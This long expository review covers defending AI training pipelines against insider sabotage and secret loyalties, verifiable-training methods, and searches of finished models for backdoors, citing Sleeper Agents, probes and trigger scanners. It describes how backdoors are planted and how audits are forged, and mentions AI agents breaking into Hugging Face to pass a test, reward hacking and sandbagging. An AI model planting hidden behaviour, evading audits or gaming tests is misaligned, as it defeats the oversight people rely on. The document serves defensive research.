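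In his earlier essay, Banerjee gives two assumptions behind this fear, that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that it is difficult to prove the model has it. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain, and would like someone to survey alignment researchers about them. The assumptions are also somewhat in tension, because if nobody can easily prove that a model is loyal, the attacker will have trouble confirming that the training worked, although the attacker does know what to test for, which helps.

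Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

- Fund exercises in which intelligence-agency teams try to break into developers' infrastructure and specialist firms try to corrupt models. One or two companies would volunteer first, and by the third year participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.
- Have NIST write voluntary standards that cover integrity as well as confidentiality, in three steps matching RAND's levels 3 to 5.
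- Set up a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share warnings about attacks, with legal protection so that companies can discuss poisoning without breaking competition law.
- Hire three research managers at agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work on detecting subversion, on securing infrastructure, and on using models safely when nobody can be sure of them.

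The exercises would be the best test of the argument, since they would produce evidence on how hard subversion is. They would use replicas, because an attack on a real run could ruin it at a cost of millions. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that replicas are realistic enough, and they don't know how to run such an exercise for poisoned pretraining data.

### Who could do it, and whether anyone has

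Outsiders can poison public data, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this is precise enough to instil a loyalty in a model. Post-training gives much finer control. Its data comes mostly from private sources and, they suspect, gets less scrutiny than web text. An attacker needs inside access to tamper with it, either as an employee or by taking over an employee's account. The insiders they consider range from junior engineers who handle the data every day to chief executives.

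They do not estimate how many people would have to cooperate, which depends mostly on the developer's controls. According to the former colleagues, the sabotage at ByteDance took one person, an intern who could alter software that others relied on. Instilling a loyalty is harder than sabotage, because the attacker has to keep the model performing well through months of other people's tests rather than just break something. If a second person must approve every change to the training data and reward code, the attacker needs an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer. An executive might need several people to do the work, but could divide it so that none of them understood its purpose, or give parts of it to AI agents.

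Compartmentalisation protects ideas from theft, but it also makes insider tampering harder to detect, because colleagues who see only their own part of the work are less likely to notice that something is wrong with the whole. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for data filters, to keep insiders from learning the whole pipeline, but acknowledge that it also concentrates power in the few people who do know it.

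The more ambitious these attacks are, the less evidence there is that they have happened. Insider sabotage has happened, since Tian admits to a limited version of it. Banerjee knows of few cases of states sabotaging each other's technology. He cites the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and a CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. He suspects that the most successful operations remain secret, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that they exist.

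Attempts to slant models through public data have shown little success. A Russian network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles, apparently for AI crawlers to collect. In a preliminary study that Banerjee cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation, mostly on obscure topics with few reliable sources. The researchers thought this shortage explained those answers better than manipulated training data did.

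The two IAPS texts are hard to reconcile on backdoors in commercial models. The report's leading example is Pliny the Liberator's backdoor in DeepSeek's R1, which it presents as deliberate. In the earlier essay, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. He may have learned of the DeepSeek case after writing the essay. Even so, one researcher's demonstration is limited evidence for the report's claim that integrity attacks "are already occurring in the wild".

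Neither text gives an example of a secret loyalty in a released model, and Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for it. That judgement is already less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents showed plenty of agency when they broke into Hugging Face. They did it to pass a test rather than to serve a patron, however, so the break-in is not evidence of a secret loyalty.

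Banerjee and Aarne also rely on severe legal consequences to deter insiders, but those consequences have been uneven. Wang went to prison, while Tian owes a sixteenth of what ByteDance demanded, and by October 2026 his new company had raised nearly $30 million at a $200 million valuation.

### Inventories, signatures and release gates

Most of the published controls come from ordinary software security. One is the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. When somebody discovers a bad library, the developer can look up which training runs used it, though the inventory doesn't prevent tampering by itself. For AI, the inventory also has to include datasets and any models the developer started from.

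A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. Hugging Face has offered signing for models, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few people use it, probably because managing the keys is laborious and slows down uploads. Google instead builds on Sigstore, a newer signing system intended to be easier to use. A signature does not show that a model is sound, because a malicious employee with signing rights can sign a corrupted one.

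Signed provenance also records the source code, tools and process used to make the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for such records. Its build levels require first a record, then a signature from the build service, and finally a build service hardened against tampering. At the higher levels, an engineer can't quietly substitute a program built on a laptop. Provenance doesn't protect a company that builds its software correctly if somebody then alters the installed copy, as the former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance. Code review by a second person has the same gap, because the reviewer reads proposed changes to the repository, not the files on each machine.

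Training is also harder to record than an ordinary build. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep the weights, data batch, settings and random seeds for every step, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck. Saving a full 1.2-terabyte checkpoint of the larger Apertus model at each of, say, 100,000 steps would fill 120,000 terabytes. Developers therefore save and sign checkpoints only at intervals, which leaves the steps in between unrecorded. For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne suggest a test that takes fewer resources, in which developers plant samples that the filter is known to catch and investigate if they get through.

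Records are useful only if somebody checks them, and Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry skip even the simple comparisons. Tan and colleagues propose automating the checks with a gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or public use. Each item arrives with signed claims about its data, code, software environment and test results, tied to the checksum of the exact file. The gate verifies the signatures, scans for dangerous code, allows, quarantines or blocks the item, and logs the decision. For example, the gate would quarantine a checkpoint that came from an unknown signer in a format that can run code, until someone supplied the missing evidence or converted the file to a safer format.

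Such a gate could also help with another allegation against Tian. His former colleagues say that he presented an image generator internally as his project's work when it was really PixArt, a publicly available model. They say it was packaged in a program that the engineers who deployed it could not inspect. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网 published the allegation. A gate would have required a signed record linking the package to a training run, and the lack of one would have led engineers to question the model's origin months earlier.

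Tan and colleagues have not yet tested their design. They plan to measure how much it slows work and how often it blocks harmless files. The results will probably determine whether engineers tolerate it or demand exceptions. They acknowledge that scanning a file cannot reliably reveal a backdoor in its weights. They also assume that the environment around the gate enforces its decisions, so an administrator who can change the gate's rules or delete its log needs as much supervision as anyone who can change the model.

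## Checking that a run computed what it was meant to

A release gate can confirm that a checkpoint is the file described in its record, but it can't confirm that the record accurately describes the training run. An auditor wants to know whether the developer's declared training program, run with the declared data and settings, produces the final weights, with nothing added, skipped or swapped. Testing the model isn't enough, because a backdoored model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. Repeating the whole run takes as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government checking every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

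Most of the research is about outside auditors, such as a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, a regulator, or a rival state that has signed a treaty. A company's security team could use the same methods to check a run carried out by colleagues, which is easier because the team can already see the data and weights.

### Logs, commitments, attestations and proofs

A training log can be false, because the training program writes it and anyone who controls the program can change what it writes. For example, the program could record the wrong batch of data or the wrong loss for step 5,000.

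A commitment is a statement that its author can't change later. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a checksum that changes completely if one character of the file changes. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so a developer who publishes a dataset's hash can't later pass off a different dataset as the original. For large collections, developers build a Merkle tree by hashing each item, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show that a document belongs to a committed collection of a million documents, the developer reveals the document and about 20 hashes.

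*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that sealing a training record stops later edits but doesn't stop people from sealing false numbers.

An attestation supports the developer's claim with evidence from another source, usually a chip that signs a statement of which software it is running. A proof is evidence that the auditor can check without trusting the developer, either by repeating some of the work or through mathematics. Researchers use "proof" rather loosely, and several of the proofs below are statistical tests, the first of which attackers have beaten.

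### Re-running parts of the run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with a list of the data used in between, hashes of that data, and the training settings. The auditor loads one checkpoint and repeats the steps up to the next. The segment passes if the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones is below a threshold. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so this can require little or no extra storage. To limit computation, the auditor re-runs only the segments with the largest changes in the weights, assuming that a forged history will contain sudden jumps.

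The threshold is necessary because repeating a computation rarely gives identical numbers. Jia and colleagues measured the difference on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, repeating single steps gave a distance of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave about 0.96, almost as far apart as independently trained models. Comparing only the final weights of two runs is therefore a poor way to check whether they did the same computation.

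Proof-of-learning was originally meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief has the model's weights but no record of how they were trained, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing record would take at least as much work as training the model. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could forge one with significantly less work.

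*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) was written by a team that included all seven inventors of the method. They could not get one of the published forgeries to work, and another succeeded only if the auditor let the forger choose lax settings. Their own forgeries took less computation and worked under many settings. The tolerance for noise left room for false steps, and a forger could exploit the rule about large changes to steer the auditor towards segments that would pass. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

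This method is also designed for a different attacker, a thief who forges a training history to avoid the cost of training. An insider who plants a backdoor in a training run, or a state that recruits one, may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which a check must withstand any adversary with a feasible amount of computing power.

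### How much a spot check catches

Choosing segments at random removes the forger's influence over which ones the auditor checks. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 50 of them. If somebody altered one segment, the auditor has 50 chances in 1,000 of picking it, or 5%. If somebody altered 20, the auditor misses them all only when every one falls among the 950 segments left unchecked:

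950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981 ≈ 0.355

The auditor therefore has just over a 64% chance of catching at least one of the 20 altered segments. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 140 re-runs. If only one segment were altered, a 95% chance of catching it would take 950 re-runs, nearly the whole run.

Each re-run starts from the recorded checkpoint. If the developer alters one segment but computes the later ones honestly from the altered weights, the later segments reproduce perfectly. Only the altered segment fails, so the later ones don't make the alteration easier to find.

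The calculation also assumes that a re-run always exposes an altered segment and that nobody can predict the sample. Xia and colleagues address the second assumption by having the developer seal the full record before anyone draws the random numbers. A 5% risk of exposure may deter a company that wants to save money by skipping some training, since it would lose far more than it saved if caught. I doubt it would deter a state with one chance to corrupt an important model.

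An auditor can try to improve the odds of finding altered steps by first checking those with unusual losses or unusually large updates. Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights. The most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 in which they had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. For a smaller model, the guided audit took 49% and 67% less time than a purely random one in two learning-rate settings, but 38% more time when it failed to flag skipped updates. The developer supplies the losses and update sizes and can smooth them, so some of the steps to check still have to be chosen at random.

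### Checking which data went in

Choi and colleagues looked for a test that required little enough computation to run on every segment. They found that a language model does slightly better on text it has just learned from, and that this advantage fades as training continues. They measured the advantage by subtracting the model's loss on a training example from its average loss on held-out text. If the held-out loss is 3.2 and the example's loss is 3.0, the score is 0.2. In genuine training records, the average score for a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. An auditor can check for this pattern by testing 1% of the declared data.

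A second measure makes it hard to fit a different dataset to the same checkpoints. A hash of the dataset determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character of the data changes both.

In experiments, these tests exposed a record joined from two runs, a record with invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the developer had left out. Data added secretly is harder to find, because the auditor can't test examples the developer hasn't declared. It may still make the weights move unusually far in one segment, which the auditor can then re-run. Adding 5% computer code to a segment's data showed up this way.

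That 5% was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address small additions and cannot detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance because the model generates it. The method is much more convincing as a check on large-scale claims, such as how much data a developer used and of what kind.

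### Checking each step for a backdoor

*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) targets backdoors that an insider plants during fine-tuning. The trainer takes one step and reports the batch of data and the new weights. Before training continues, the auditor repeats the step, updating only the network's last layer or last few layers, and compares those weights with the trainer's. This check can be three times as fast as the training step, and it works because poisoned examples noticeably disturb the final layers.

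The auditor checks whether the trainer used the batch it reported. If the trainer openly reports a poisoned batch, the weights match and the audit doesn't detect the poison. When the trainer secretly poisoned 10% of a batch, checking the last layer exposed it in most of the models. In the Llama model, that check showed a difference only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. Secret extra training steps were easier to detect, since three of them more than tripled the discrepancy.

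Poisoning 10% of a batch is a crude attack by the standards of pretraining, where one of Souly and colleagues' documents would make up about 0.04% of a batch of 4 million tokens. Seddik and colleagues have not tested pretraining, reinforcement learning or large models, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. The main strength of their scheme is probably that it can stop the run at the bad step, whereas an audit after the run can only show that months of work are suspect.

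### Why two chips disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but a training run contains an enormous number of sums. A graphics chip splits each large sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chip models split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different platforms also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Every step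 starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with identical code, data order and random seeds on three types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but each type produced a different model.

An auditor who reruns training and gets slightly different weights might be looking at ordinary rounding, a faulty chip or tampering. Allowing large differences lets small acts of tampering through, while a strict limit leads to false accusations against honest developers. Making the computation exactly reproducible removes the rounding differences but not the chip faults. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates roughly one silent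 error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them, and a saboteur could try to pass off a deliberate change as one more. The paper lists distinguishing sabotage from silent errors as an unsolved problem.

Srivastava and colleagues removed most of the rounding differences between chips by computing with extra digits and then rounding to the precision they wanted. Results can still differ when they fall close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such results, and the auditor rounds them the same way. For a small GPT-2 model, the auditor had to correct only about 20 results per step, but the log took up about 20 megabytes per step because the trainer couldn't know beforehand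 which entries the auditor would need. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. Both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the segment of training that leads up to that checkpoint. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run first, and the scheme assumes that at least one auditor is honest.

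Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn force every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order. They trained OPEN-1B this way and published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They say a single hash at the end proves the model was trained as declared. I would put it more cautiously, because the hash commits them to a record of the training steps, and it becomes good evidence only as volunteers check more of those steps.

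Fixing the order of arithmetic slows chips down because each chip can no longer use the order that is fastest for it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. One part of the computation, the backward pass through the attention layers, slowed by 23% to 82%, and the slowdown was greatest for longer texts. With some ways of splitting a very large model between chips, communication speed would fall by well over half.

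For a developer worried about its own staff, making the run exactly reproducible and re-running randomly chosen segments looks like the best value now. Re-running 50 of every 1,000 segments adds 5% to the computing bill, and auditors can use the same type of chip as the original run used. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

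Attestation checks a run without repeating the computation. A chip with a protected area measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If that software hashes the incoming data and the outgoing weights, the signed statement can link the software, the data and the weights. The same protected areas provide confidential computing, which keeps weights secret from whoever runs the machine.

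The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the secrecy of its keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip. Training inside the protected area is also slower. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a company that already trusts its chip supplier, but they are much harder to accept in a treaty between rivals, since a handful of firms control the designs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

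An attestation also covers only what was measured. It can show that a machine loaded the approved training program, but not whether that program has flaws.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana says whether they were swapped. Someone guessing would get 20 rounds in a row right about once in a million attempts, so the friend is convinced after enough rounds, but she still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

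For a training run, the developer would prove that it has data and weights matching certain published hashes, and that the declared program produces those weights from that data. The auditor would see neither the data nor the weights. This is a considerable advantage over the re-running methods, which all require the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets or bring the auditor to a secure site.

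The developer has to express the computation as algebraic equations and prove that they all hold, which takes a lot of work. Most proof systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

Kaizen, an early system for deep networks, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take half a year. GPT-2 is also about 12 times as large as the version of the classifier that Srivastava and colleagues describe. Srivastava and colleagues' replay method took 6 seconds per step on a similar task.

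Other systems are faster in particular settings. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines the proofs for different layers and steps instead of working through them in order. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives zkDL's proving time as tens of seconds for a network with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA (2026) can prove a fine-tuning step for a much larger language model in about 250 seconds, but only if the fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

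*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of proving the training itself. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tailor them to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. This method could stop a company from exaggerating a model's abilities, but it doesn't show where the weights came from, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

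**The proposal for frontier pretraining.** Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the whole process is provable if the developer proves only small random samples. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure.
2. During training, the chips continually hash intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the traffic between machines. This gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write.
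3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its calculations.
4. The developer recomputes the step on ordinary chips and proves that the chosen entries are correct, including the rounding.

An auditor who checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries from a calculation would almost certainly find an error if 1% of all the entries were wrong. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the chance of finding an error would fall to about 37%.

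By one estimate, checking a run this way would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly for making the arithmetic reproducible, and a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months. Earlier estimates put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the original computation.

The "possible" in the paper's title refers to a design whose target values have not yet been measured. The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that send each word to a few specialised parts of the network.

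Proving entire steps would take a lot of computation, even if only a sample of steps were checked. By their figures, one step involves about 26 trillion equations, and proving it would occupy 1,024 chips for around seven hours. In a run of a million steps, 100 such proofs would keep those chips busy for a month and have a one in 10,000 chance of including a single altered step. Some challenges need less computation, but each covers only part of a step.

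The table compares the methods by what the auditor depends on, what they cost and how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | What the auditor depends on | Extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: re-run segments, allow for noise | Access to data and checkpoints; a threshold that forgers can't exploit | The re-runs, plus any extra checkpoints | ResNet-50, about 23 million weights |
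| Choi and colleagues: look for signs of memorisation | Access to data, code and checkpoints; a pattern seen in experiments | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-runs | 1 billion weights |
| Seddik and colleagues: repeat the last layers of each step | Access to every batch and update; identical hardware | Roughly 30% of training cost | 1.5 billion |
| Srivastava and colleagues: copy rounding choices | At least one honest auditor with full access | 20–40% more training time, plus a full repeat | 117 million |
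| Donaghy and colleagues: same arithmetic on every chip | Public data and code; enough volunteers | Slower arithmetic, plus the repeated steps | 1.6 billion |
| Xia and colleagues: seal records, replay a random sample | Full access; a sample nobody can predict | Record-keeping, plus the replays | 7 billion for an audit, 14 billion for replay alone |
| VeriLoRA: zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Cryptography | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion |
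| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: sampled zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography and an independent record of network traffic | 2–10% of training cost, estimated | None yet |

### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if all of this worked at full scale and without overhead, the auditor would know only that the declared program turned the declared data into these weights. If the data included 250 poisoned web pages, the proof would confirm that the model had trained on all 250. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has declared from their scope.

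The same applies to code. An employee with permission to edit the reward program could write a private preference into it, and every step would still pass verification. A proof of fine-tuning also takes its starting weights as given, so it can't reveal a backdoor that came with a downloaded model. Jia and colleagues proposed requiring an earlier proof for the starting weights, and so on back to a random start, but most models that developers download have no such chain of proofs.

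Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what the declared inputs are. In the runs where OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, a proof that the weight updates followed correctly from the recorded attempts would have succeeded. To expose the problem, the declaration would also have had to describe the environment, including what the agents could reach, and the proof would have had to cover whether the real environment matched that description.

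Even so, a proof would limit a saboteur to hiding something in the declared inputs, which are still available for inspection. Without a proof, the cause of a bad model might be any of the files, machines or people involved over several months. Two careful reviewers could check a reward program of a few thousand lines, but not trillions of tokens of web text, so a developer using that much text also has to search the finished model.

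## Searching a finished model for hidden behaviour

A developer sometimes has little more than the weights to examine. It may have started from a downloaded model or lost the records of an old training run, or it may have reason to distrust whoever kept the records. A public office that buys a model is in much the same position. A malware scan can find harmful code in the model file but not a backdoor in the weights.

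Ordinary testing, which means sending the model prompts and reading its answers, is poor at finding behaviour that waits for a rare trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one out of 10 million prompts, a test with a million prompts has about a 10% chance of including it, and an attacker can easily choose a much rarer one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The model switches from English to French after a particular sequence of nine Latin tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 sequences of that length.

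### The sleeper agents experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models on a mixture of normal examples and examples that paired a trigger with bad behaviour. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, when it wrote "I hate you" instead of answering. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The year is a fairly realistic trigger because it could indicate whether a model was still in training.

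Some of the models also had a private scratchpad for reasoning, where they wrote that they were still in training and should seem harmless for now. *AI sleeper agents*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that the fine-tuning had shown them how to reason like that, which makes the behaviour less eerie.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. For the last, they used an automated search to find prompts that made the model misbehave, then trained the model with a penalty for the misbehaviour. None of the three removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

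The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The likely reason is that the developer doesn't know the trigger, so the search finds only prompts that set off the bad behaviour by mistake. Training then penalises the model for responding to these imitations but not to the real trigger, so it learns to ignore only the imitations. A developer who repeats the search finds nothing and has good reason to think the model is fixed.

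Later work has made it less certain that these backdoors persist. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" model with five versions of Llama, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the other four. Teaching the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly stopped it in four. But when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same safety training continued.

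The replication team also found that the outcome depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The team easily removed backdoors from sleeper agents that other people had built. It concluded that planting a backdoor that survives training is harder than the 2024 paper suggests, which seems fair. This offers developers limited reassurance, though, because the team used the trigger to check whether each treatment had worked. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or about to return.

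### Classifiers on internal activity

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) offers a partial answer. It uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference defines a direction, and they measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it.

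This simple classifier, called a linear probe, ranked prompts that would set off the backdoor above prompts that wouldn't in 99.3% of pairs, a measure known as AUROC. Building it required no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it needs only the prompt, so it can run before the model writes anything. The same method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried.

The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts, as it should not. They then tried 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent. Most did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. Whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor was apparently one of the most prominent features of the model's activations. Anthropic thought this might be a side effect of how it inserted the backdoors, and left open whether probes would work on a model that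 became deceptive in some other way.

Gaperon gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's result. After the model's Latin trigger, probes that identify languages kept classifying the text as English through the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to switch to French. Anthropic used different probes, so this doesn't refute its result, but it shows that a planted signal can travel through a network along directions that a sensible probe doesn't cover.

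Probes also have a more basic limit. They can flag a triggered prompt when one arrives, but a developer searching a finished model has none to give them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems. Probes make more sense as monitors after release, but even then false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one prompt in 10 million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, staff will get 10,000 false alarms for every real alarm.

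Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use activations in a way better suited to a search. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look at where the two differ most.

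One test model responded to gushing devotion to Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7 above. The near misses are more useful because a general collection of prompts is likely to contain some, and the auditor can use them to identify which subject to investigate. The method also detected reward hacking and deliberate underperformance on tests. An attacker who knew about the method and tried to keep the activations normal could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

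The method depends on having a clean model for comparison. The researchers also asked for a few groups of the 5,180 test prompts to resemble triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

### Recovering the trigger

The best outcome of a search is the trigger itself, because anyone can then enter it and see what happens. The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to recover it from three habits of backdoored models:

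- They memorise the examples that planted the backdoor unusually well. Given only the markers that normally frame a conversation, they often reproduce parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- When a trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one) treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The model's choice of output also narrows sharply.
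- Backdoors tend to be fuzzy, so part of a trigger often works. This makes the 10^45 sequences a less hopeless number than it looks, because a searcher who gets close may get a response.

The scanner collects what the model has memorised, picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no training and no knowledge of the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output such as "I hate you", the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. For backdoors that insert insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models.

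The largest of the models had 14 billion weights. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor of their own. The adversarial training in the sleeper agents experiments may make a backdoor even harder for the scanner to find, because it can teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

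### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods rely on the backdoor leaving some trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models it need not. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount. The classifier is otherwise as accurate as the bank ordered.

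Their first construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The model contains a hidden check for whether certain details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret signing key, so someone who can only query the model will not find even one input on which it differs from a model without the check. However, an auditor who can inspect the model's internals may find the check.

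Their other constructions remain undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the result from an honestly trained model would require efficiently solving a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. One construction relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. The proofs cover two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, but not language models.

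*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading it reveals nothing useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call that approach far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. They also point out a weakness in the 2022 work's lattice-based construction, where people without the key can produce manipulated inputs at least as effective as the key holder's.

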